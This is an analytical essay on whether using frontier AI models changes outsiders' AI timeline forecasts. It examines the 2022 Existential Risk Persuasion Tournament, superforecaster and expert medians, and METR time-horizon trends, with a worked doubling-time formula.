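# Does hands-on use of frontier AI models change outsiders' AI timeline forecasts?

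## The exposure hypothesis and the forecasters it concerns

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, given as a date or as probabilities by certain years. Most surveys ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, though the wording differs between surveys. Timelines vary widely, partly by occupation. Economists and generalist forecasters have tended to expect advanced AI later than many people in the AI field.

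The difference was easy to see in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives median dates for "advanced AI" of 2060 among superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of very accurate forecasts) and 2046 among experts. Superforecasters also put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%. A few weeks after ChatGPT came out, the forecasting team Samotsvety, whose members had followed AI much more closely, put it at 31%, under a different definition of AGI.

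AI researchers as a whole were less far from the superforecasters than this suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six top AI venues. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts their median at 2047 for AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than people. The same question had produced a date 13 years later in 2022, so the typical AI researcher was then also at about 2060, though for a harder target. Insiders' forecasts then moved a long way in a single year.

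The exposure hypothesis is that outsiders held long timelines because they had not worked with frontier models (the most capable models available at the time), and that they would shorten their timelines if they did. This prediction could hold even if lack of exposure does not explain the long timelines. The rival explanations are that outsiders based their forecasts on decades of overhyped AI, that their professions reward caution, and that they expected economic bottlenecks to limit the effect of whatever the models could do.

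### Who has argued for it

The economist Tyler Cowen made the bluntest case. In Marginal Revolution's *o1 pro* (2025), a February post about an OpenAI model that then cost $200 a month, he told readers who did not know the model that "your observations about the shortcomings of AI models should be discounted rather severely." He used o1 pro many times a day and found it very hard to come up with an economics question it could not answer. He was amazed how few people would pay for even a month's trial.

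Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, offered a version of the exposure hypothesis in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 10 April 2026. Karpathy described a growing gap in how people understand what AI can do, and attributed it to which products they use and what they use them for. OpenAI's free voice mode "will fumble the dumbest questions", he wrote, while the company's best paid coding agent could spend an hour successfully restructuring an entire code base. As a result, he argued, people who had tried a free chatbot the year before and laughed at its mistakes were talking past people who paid for agents and used them for programming, mathematics or research.

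Peter McCluskey, who took part in the 2022 tournament, had earlier complained that many fellow superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had disappointed before. In an account that the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted in 2023, he wrote, "I didn't find a way to get them to look closely enough".

These remarks support only part of the hypothesis. Cowen and Karpathy were arguing about who is fit to judge current models, and neither predicted that a sceptic who tried one would shorten their timeline. McCluskey did connect his peers' inattention to a forecast, since he thought it left the group with large disagreements about whether AI would have a big impact this century. But he wanted them to look closely at AI, which in mid-2022 could have meant reading about it as easily as using it. Drawing a claim about timelines from any of the three requires the further assumption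 that someone who understands today's models better will also expect AGI sooner.

### Superforecasters and economists

Superforecasters are experienced participants in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments whose forecasts proved accurate. Participants put probabilities on questions, mostly geopolitical and economic, that would have answers fairly soon, so the organisers could compare the forecasts with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has since enrolled superforecasters in LEAP, which the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year panel that also includes AI experts and the public.

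This selection is of limited use for a question about 2060 because it picks out people who do well on questions that resolve quickly. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their advantage carries over to technical fields such as AI or to forecasts over decades. The selection also doesn't require any knowledge of AI. 80,000 Hours lists that as a weakness of the 2022 group, along with the fact that some of the group's forecasts about the growth of computing power for training had already proved wrong.

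Samotsvety's members were also very successful forecasters, but they had engaged much more deeply with AI than the XPT superforecasters. According to 80,000 Hours, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by around 2029, while the XPT superforecasters gave the same chance by 2047 or 2048. This gap is consistent with the exposure hypothesis, but 80,000 Hours notes that it could also reflect selection, if people who already expect AI to matter are the ones who study it. The Samotsvety forecasts were also made slightly later, after ChatGPT's release.

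There is less evidence on economists, and the available numbers mostly concern growth. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham (2026), an economist who used to work at OpenAI, writes that he expected his economist friends to ask why he was wasting time on "ideas so obviously wrong" and his AI friends to ask the same about "ideas so obviously right." His own case fits the exposure hypothesis badly. He had worked on the economics of AI for two years before he seriously asked himself what would follow if computers could do everything people can. He attributes the change to reflection, and his draft mentions no encounter with a model.

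### How the definition moves the date

The XPT and the survey that followed it asked roughly the same group about several versions of advanced AI, so we can compare how their forecasts change with the version. All figures below are medians from Hadshar.

| What has to happen | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI": one system passes four specified tests | 2060 | 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
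| AGI: cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms the economy as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI: world output in one year beats the previous record year by more than 15% | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

The four tests in the first row are fairly concrete. A system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to catch it out, answer questions across diverse fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. Superforecasters gave 2060 for a system that passes all four, with a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120. For the Bostrom question, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, places the superforecasters' 50% point at 2081. Changing the question moves their date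 by 21 years, more than the 14 years between superforecasters and experts on the first row.

The superforecasters expected AI that can replace human labour even later, giving it a 13% chance by 2070. The comparison is imperfect because that figure comes from a follow-up survey of 78 superforecasters, with no discussion and no rewards for accuracy, whereas 32 to 34 answered the question about the four tests. However, Hadshar found the same pattern among the people who answered both. In a separate 2022 survey reported in the same forum post, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, under yet another definition.

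Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. About 26% of superforecasters in the follow-up survey gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. The experts' answers were also inconsistent, at 36% and 61%. 80,000 Hours reports a similar inconsistency among the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, who gave a 50% chance of AI doing all *tasks* by 2047 but a 20% chance of it automating all *occupations* by 2079. It finds this puzzling because occupations are bundles of tasks.

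Two polls that use different definitions can produce timelines twenty years apart even if nobody has changed their mind. Testing whether using a model changed a person's timeline therefore requires asking the identical question before and after.

### Kinds of exposure

Exposure to AI can mean anything from reading a newspaper article to delegating a week of work to an AI system. Reading is the most common form, and it involves no hands-on use. McCluskey thought reading could push people in the wrong direction, since anyone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of overselling, with real AI always about 30 years away.

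A short chat with a free model counts as use, but the model may be a poor guide to the frontier. In December 2024 Cowen challenged his readers to stump o1, OpenAI's strong reasoning model at the time. The economist Scott Sumner, writing at Econlib, could not find o1, so he asked the much weaker 4o mini a question about oil prices, which it got wrong despite several hints. His commenters gave o1 the same question and it answered correctly. Karpathy's voice-mode example shows the same problem. Willison pointed out that in April 2026 voice mode still ran on a model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, although people assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, reports that OpenAI upgraded voice mode in July and let it pass harder requests to GPT-5.5.

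Regular use at work, such as Cowen's daily use of o1 pro, is different because the person brings real questions and knows what a good answer looks like. It does not guarantee agreement, though. Cowen and Sumner, both economists, reached opposite verdicts on output from the same model in a subject they both knew well. Sumner read an essay on inflation that o1 had written for Cowen and found mostly clichés and irrelevant remarks. "But o1 is not a good economist", he concluded, though he granted that AI impressed him highly outside his own field.

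Another kind of use is delegation, where the user gives an agent a long task, lets it work with files and tools, and checks the result. Karpathy had gone furthest with this. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reported in March that Karpathy was in a "state of psychosis" trying to figure out what was possible. Users can learn things from delegation that they can't learn from chat, above all whether a model can keep a job on track for hours. But Karpathy also said that recent gains were concentrated in technical work, so an economist who pays for the best agent and asks it for writing advice may see little of what excites programmers.

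When someone last used the models also matters. In January 2026 Willison called GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, an inflection point at which models could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems. Someone who had used agents every day but stopped in summer 2025 would have missed this change.

### Capability, growth and catastrophe

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given capability. Much of the evidence about outsiders instead measures their expectations of economic growth or catastrophe, neither of which can be inferred from the date they forecast.

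*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about their expectations. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, by the Forecasting Research Institute's count. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow at 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in a typical official or private medium-run forecast, even though they also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Economists defended this modest figure by pointing to electrification, the car and the personal computer, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

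Cunningham finds this combination hard to accept. Suppose AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour, and 100 million human-equivalent AIs double in number every year, so that the effective US workforce roughly doubles too. In the standard production function $Y = A K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$, where $Y$ is output, $A$ productivity, $K$ capital and $L$ labour, doubling $L$ multiplies output by $2^{2/3}$, or about 1.59. (Cunningham's draft says output would rise by a third, which understates his case.) Capital then grows as well, and before long output roughly doubles each year. The argument depends on perfect substitution. If some tasks still need people, those tasks limit overall growth, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* identifies slow-growing human labour as the main drag on growth in models of this kind. Cunningham replies that a world with such bottlenecks does not yet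 have AGI, and he admits he cannot tell how much of the dispute is about the definition of AGI.

Cowen's views show how much a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive can differ from their forecast of its economic effects. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) appeared in the same month that he told people to discount the views of anyone unfamiliar with o1 pro. It argues that the less productive parts of an economy tend to take up a growing share of it, and that these parts, many of them run or subsidised by government, would be slow to adopt AI. Cunningham counts both Cowen and Karpathy among the people who seem to think AGI could arrive without radically changing the world. If heavy users can believe that, an experiment that gave economists a frontier model and then asked them about GDP might find no change in their GDP forecasts, even if every participant now expected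 AGI ten years sooner.

Forecasts of catastrophe are even further removed. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters 0.38%, although both groups put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 90%. Astral Codex Ten recounts that when the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median extinction forecast rose only to 1%. Even superforecasters who accepted the earlier date would have stayed well below the experts on extinction, because the two groups also disagreed about what AGI would do once it existed.

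## How using a model could move a forecast date

Trying a frontier model gives a person information about present AI, so it can change their forecast of future AI only by changing a belief that the forecast depends on. The likely candidates are beliefs about what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, and whether reports of its progress can be trusted. Use can push any of these up or down, so the exposure hypothesis requires both that use is informative and that outsiders had expected too little of the models.

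### What a person can learn by using a model

Suppose an economist last tried a chatbot in 2023 and assumes that models still do little more than write plausible text. She gives a current agent a dataset and a question, and an hour later she has an analysis that she would have accepted from a research assistant. She now thinks AI has less progress left to make, so if her other beliefs stay the same, her forecast date moves closer.

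How much closer depends on what she infers about the tasks she didn't try. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied this kind of inference by telling people whether a model had answered one question correctly and recording how that changed their expectations for a second. One participant said, "This question is just math, it should know". Another said the model "had a problem with an easy question". Such reasoning works less well for AI than for people, because AI's abilities are uneven even within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Two researchers who tried the same agent on different tasks could therefore form opposite impressions of it.

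A person needs to have used models from different dates to judge how fast AI is improving, because a single session contains almost no information about speed. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the length of programming task, measured by how long a person takes, that successive models could complete. GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, managed about 30 seconds, GPT-4 four minutes, o1 40 minutes, GPT-5 three hours and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours. That is about ten and a half doublings in a little over three years, so someone who had tried only the first and last of these models could in principle work out that the length doubled every four months or so.

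Nobody's memory is that exact. People also tend to bring harder problems to better models, so AI may seem to fail them about as often even as it improves. Successive releases can also disappoint. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant models completing eight-hour tasks by August. Progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

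The third belief, about trust, could matter more than the other two. Most of what anyone knows about AI progress comes from reports, many of them from companies that sell AI. An outsider who discounts these reports can test one of their claims by trying the model. If the claim holds up, that one session could change her view of the whole trend, because she has a reason to discount the other claims less, including claims about the speed of progress that she could never check herself.

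Trust in a source can change forecasts even when hands-on use plays no obvious part. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought AI-driven AI research was further off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was puzzled by these reactions, because people inside the companies had been saying the same thing loudly for some time. Apparently the experts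 needed to hear it from an independent organisation, even though Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. Outsiders couldn't have checked the finding by using the models themselves, because the strongest models behind it were unreleased.

Finally, using a model can make timelines longer. Someone who has read that AI can do two days of skilled work, and then watches it mishandle a spreadsheet, will reasonably conclude that AI has further to go than she thought. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI companies' own data should lead us to expect such failures. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on real tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far shorter than benchmarks suggest. The effect also depends on what the person needs. Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes a passage pointing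 out that a system that succeeds half the time is transformative for someone who checks the output and keeps the good attempts, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

### Experienced and described evidence

Most outsiders who try a frontier model have already read something about what it can do. Trying it should move their forecasts further only if they learn something new or give more weight to experience than to reading. Psychologists and economists have studied the second possibility, though with games and gambles rather than AI.

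Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008), in *The Tree of Experience in the Forest of Information*, had people play repeated games in which they were randomly rematched every round. Everyone saw what all the other players had done. Their choices responded more strongly to the actions of players they had faced than to those of players they had only observed, even though both kinds of information were equally useful. If this carries over to AI, an economist who had read many accurate reports of a model's performance could still change her mind after using it for an afternoon.

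Giving more weight to firsthand experience does not necessarily make a judgment more accurate. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared people who read descriptions of gambles with people who learned about them by drawing sample outcomes. One choice was between an 80% chance of winning 4 (and otherwise nothing) and a certain 3. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The samplers chose as if they gave too little weight to the less common outcome, winning nothing. Fox and Hadar (2006) replied that sampling error explains most of this, because people drew few samples and many of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied, or never saw it.

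That explanation fits a short trial of an AI model rather well. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake on one task in 20. Someone who tries it on ten tasks has a 60% chance of seeing no serious mistakes. She would then overestimate its reliability, and a published failure rate would have given her a more accurate picture. A short trial can also lead her to underestimate a model that occasionally solves very hard problems, because she may not see it solve one.

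Reading about a model's capabilities can also be enough to move a forecast, without any use of the model. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) cited this measurement in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative". But she works at METR, understands how it makes its estimates and follows them closely. An outsider may need to see the model work before giving the same number much weight.

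### METR's time horizon

The length of task that Cotra was forecasting is METR's time horizon. It gives us a way to put numbers on an outsider's mistake.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. Using the logarithm of that time, we can write the curve as

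$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H_0)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $b$ controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and $H_0$ is the time horizon. At $t = H_0$ the chance of success is one half.

A 16-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on their first day, so they overstate how long someone familiar with the work would need.

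METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task suite and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. Other estimates of the doubling time are a little longer. Greenblatt had found around 135 days for the first part of 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

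The current level of capability is harder to measure than the speed of progress. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published a post with results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

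### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until AI reaches a required horizon is

$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

Here $H_0$ is the current horizon, $H^*$ is the required horizon and $d$ is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, each of which takes $d$.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the required horizon is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and the true current horizon is 16 hours. An outsider who hasn't used recent models believes the current horizon is 1 hour. Reaching 2,000 hours takes about 7 doublings from 16 hours ($\log_2 125 \approx 6.97$) and about 11 from 1 hour ($\log_2 2000 \approx 10.97$).

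| Doubling time | Months away from the true 16 hours | Months away from the believed 1 hour | Effect of correcting the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 | 44 | 16 months |
| 7 months | 49 | 77 | 28 months |

The outsider therefore underestimates current AI by a factor of 16. Correcting this large error brings the forecast date forward by 16 to 28 months, which is small compared with the differences in surveys. For a disagreement about current capability alone to produce the 14-year gap between superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament, one side would have to be wrong by 24 doublings, assuming a seven-month doubling time. If the true horizon were 16 hours, that side would have to believe that AI can only handle tasks that take a person about three milliseconds.

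If the same outsider instead thinks the horizon doubles every two years, her date is about 22 years away. Showing her that the current horizon is really 16 hours would bring it down to 14 years. This is a much larger shift than in the table because each doubling adds two years to her forecast. Also convincing her that the doubling time is seven months would bring it down to about four years. A single session with a model would therefore move forecasts the most for people who think progress is slow, but most of their disagreement with insiders would remain unless the session also changed their view of the trend.

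Raising the required horizon a hundredfold, to 200,000 hours, delays the forecast date by only 27 months at the faster doubling time and 47 at the slower one. A forecaster who accepts the trend but puts AGI decades away has to think that no horizon on software tasks would amount to AGI, or that some obstacle will stop the trend or delay what comes after it. The obstacle could be a shortage of computing power, regulation, a missing scientific idea or the difficulty of physical work. People learn little about most of these obstacles from using today's models.

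### What the formula assumes

The formula treats horizons on METR's tasks as a stand-in for whatever the survey question asks about. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks this is a serious mistake because the tasks are scored automatically, few of them penalize errors or involve scarce resources, and none require working with other agents. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Economists may therefore see a much shorter horizon in their own work than programmers do.

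Naam calculates that METR-style horizon estimates are 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks, both at 80% success. That is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster speed and 35 at the slower one. A user who discovered this gap could lengthen her timeline by more than the outsider in the illustration shortened hers. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies, which would raise $d$ as well. But OpenAI's own figures show substantial growth over a longer period, with success on two-to-four-hour research tasks rising from 23% in March to 46% in October.

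The illustration also makes the strong assumption that doubling time is constant. Knowing the current level matters less if progress accelerates and more if it slows. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the recent acceleration, forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest instead that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose the first doubling takes about four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. The two dates in the illustration become 21 and 27 months, so the outsider's mistake shifts her forecast by only about half a year. If each doubling is 10% longer instead, the dates are 38 and 74 months, and the mistake shifts her forecast by three years.

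It's also unclear whether all doublings are equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the apparent leap from GPT-4 to o1 in Lee's list falls within that easier range. On this account, someone who judged the speed of AI progress from those two models would have been too optimistic about what came next.

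Lastly, the true value of $H_0$ in the formula is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, nearly as many as the four that separate the outsider's estimate from the truth in the illustration. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An expert who follows the measurements closely can be confident that the horizon is growing fast and still be wrong about the date by a year or more.

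### What the exposure hypothesis predicts

If lack of use explains much of why outsiders held long timelines, five things should be true.

1. People should give earlier dates after their first serious use of a frontier model, on the same question they answered before. They should also move more than similar people who only read about the model, or else the information did the work and not the use. A shift of a year or two would fit a correction of the level. A shift of ten years would suggest that use had changed what they believed about speed, or whom they trusted.

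2. At any given time, people who use AI more should expect AGI sooner, even after controlling for age, occupation, technical knowledge and earlier interest in AI. Without those controls, selection could produce the pattern, as it may have done with Samotsvety.

3. The gap between outsiders and insiders should shrink as use spreads, mainly because outsiders move. It isn't enough for outsiders' dates to get earlier, since new models give insiders a reason to shorten their timelines too.

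4. Heavy users with long timelines should be rare. A few exceptions would do little harm to the hypothesis, but if many people delegate work to the best agents every day and still put AGI decades away, then their disagreement with insiders has some other source.

5. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do should move more than forecasts of economic growth, since trying a model gives people little reason to drop the economic bottlenecks they expect.

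## The 2022 persuasion tournament, held before ChatGPT

The superforecasters' median date of 2060 for advanced AI comes from the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute designed partly to find out whether people who disagree about the future can persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and few of them changed their minds. An advocate of the exposure hypothesis could say that the superforecasters needed to use the models, and that argument alone would not have been enough. The results are compatible with that explanation but can't confirm it, because the tournament didn't require anyone to use a model.

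### How the tournament worked

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change and long-run risk in general. These figures come from the tournament's full report, which lists the experts by field, 32 of them in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same figures when it announced the first accuracy results in September 2025. Hadshar reverses them, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

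According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament. Those who stayed did not answer every question, so only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their own forecasts, then refined them in teams, which also wrote up the main arguments on each side. Superforecasters and experts exchanged views only in the later stages. One participant recalled that by then everyone had been working on the tournament for months, and that the rules no longer required anyone to post in the forum.

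The organisers paid participants for accuracy and for persuasion. Accuracy is easy to reward on a question about 2024, but a question about 2100 resolves too late for payment, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each participant gave a forecast, also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and was scored on the accuracy of those predictions. Participants who predicted the others well and also wrote persuasive explanations earned bonuses.

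This is a clever way to make people take distant questions seriously, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that past experiments had validated it. But the money gave participants a stronger reason to study each other than to study AI. A superforecaster who tried GPT-3 (OpenAI's main language model at the time) and privately moved her AGI date from 2060 to 2035 would have earned nothing directly from being right.

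### What each group forecast

The main timeline question asked when "the first unified AI system" to pass the four tests would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The nine AI experts gave 2046, the same as the 23 or 24 experts of all kinds who answered. Specialists in nuclear war, pandemics and other fields apparently expected advanced AI about as soon as the AI experts did, so the 14-year gap between superforecasters and experts on this question doesn't seem to come from a difference in knowledge of AI.

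The other questions gave similar results. The five AI experts who answered gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with 3% for all experts, but the two groups' forecasts for 2050 and 2100 were almost the same. In the survey after the tournament, AI experts gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the 25% from all experts and not far above the superforecasters' 13%.

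The AI experts had presumably spent more time with AI systems than the nuclear experts had, yet their timelines weren't clearly shorter, which is not what the exposure hypothesis would predict. With five or nine AI experts, this comparison can't settle much, but it doesn't suggest that AI use explains the gap between experts and superforecasters. The experts may have forecast earlier dates because they had spent years among people who expected AGI soon. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

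The tournament's best-known result is the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The question counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, recalls the AI numbers as 1% and 6%, but those are the tournament's medians for extinction from all causes.

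The eightfold difference in estimates of AI extinction risk doesn't seem to come only from unfamiliarity with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. Using a language model would hardly change anyone's view of nuclear war, so some of the disagreement must have come from how dangerous people thought the world was in general.

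### How far the groups moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the earlier announcement, this was true even of the most active participants.

Forecasts did change within the groups. Hadshar compares the standard deviation of individual forecasts at the start and at the end.

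| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 38% narrower | 35% wider |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 42% narrower | 207% wider |

The superforecasters' forecasts converged, while the AI experts' diverged. The experts' figures deserve little weight, because in a group of five, one person can triple the spread, and dropouts change it too. The superforecasters' convergence suggests that discussion did influence people, or at least that superforecasters paid attention to each other, although it did not close the gap with the experts.

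### What participants knew about the models of 2022

The superforecasters knew about the progress of 2022. In the team summaries that Hadshar quotes, one team described as astounding the text generators GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The same team knew that the date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had come forward by 15 years within months. Another team reported that none of its members doubted that AI had developed tremendously.

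They disagreed about how much this progress should count. One team described the main difference as "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". People who took the long view pointed to the record of failed predictions about AI. Others doubted that larger versions of the same models would be enough, or expected that combining several skills in one system would be much harder than mastering each of them. One team noted that probably nobody was trying to build a system with exactly the four abilities in the question, so the world might have to wait for a far more capable system that had them as a by-product. Someone who held this view could have been amazed by GPT-3 and still have forecast 2060.

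There is little evidence of which participants had used AI models rather than just read about them. Several teams cited Gato, a DeepMind system that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. DeepMind never released Gato, so these participants can only have read about it. GPT-3 and the image generators were open to the public by the end of the tournament, and some participants had surely tried them. The organisers surveyed participants before and after the tournament, but the institute's posts on the results don't mention a question about which models anyone had used. This makes it impossible to compare the dates that users and non-users forecast.

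Peter McCluskey's account is the most useful one from a participant. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. "I didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", he wrote, although he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. He mostly describes a shortage of arguments and evidence, although his complaint that he couldn't get sceptical colleagues to look closely at AI seems to support the exposure hypothesis. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain why it was underhyped. He had the impression that the most general AI systems had overtaken about 10% of human cognition by 2022, up from under 1% a decade earlier, but he never managed to turn this into solid evidence.

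McCluskey's one clear success was with a colleague who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and after reading it the colleague began to think the problem might be solvable. No model in 2022 could have taught him this convincingly.

Another participant made the opposite complaint, that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their views. Each man saw only part of the tournament, but if both are roughly right, the superforecasters were often arguing with experts who had little technical knowledge to share.

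It's also unclear what the superforecasters would have concluded if the organisers had made them use GPT-3 for a week. It could write a fluent essay on almost any subject, which would have surprised people who had only read about it, but it also made things up and got simple arithmetic wrong. A sceptic who tested it on mathematics might well have moved their forecast later.

### What the lack of convergence shows

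The tournament is good evidence that argument, even with financial incentives, did not close the gap between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the debate, which several participants found unimpressive.

McCluskey thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly by setting 59 questions and asking everyone to work on at least 15, preferably more. He would have spent the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In the comments under the institute's announcement, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. His team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that comment threads were enough and had wanted to set up calls. These are a handful of people who chose to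 comment, so they may not be typical. Still, it would be rash to conclude from this tournament that superforecasters can't be persuaded to forecast earlier dates.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when a question won't be settled for decades and they don't risk embarrassment. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. This is better evidence about the experts' stubbornness than about the superforecasters'. But the exposure hypothesis doesn't explain why the experts also refused to change their forecasts, since they can hardly have lacked exposure to AI.

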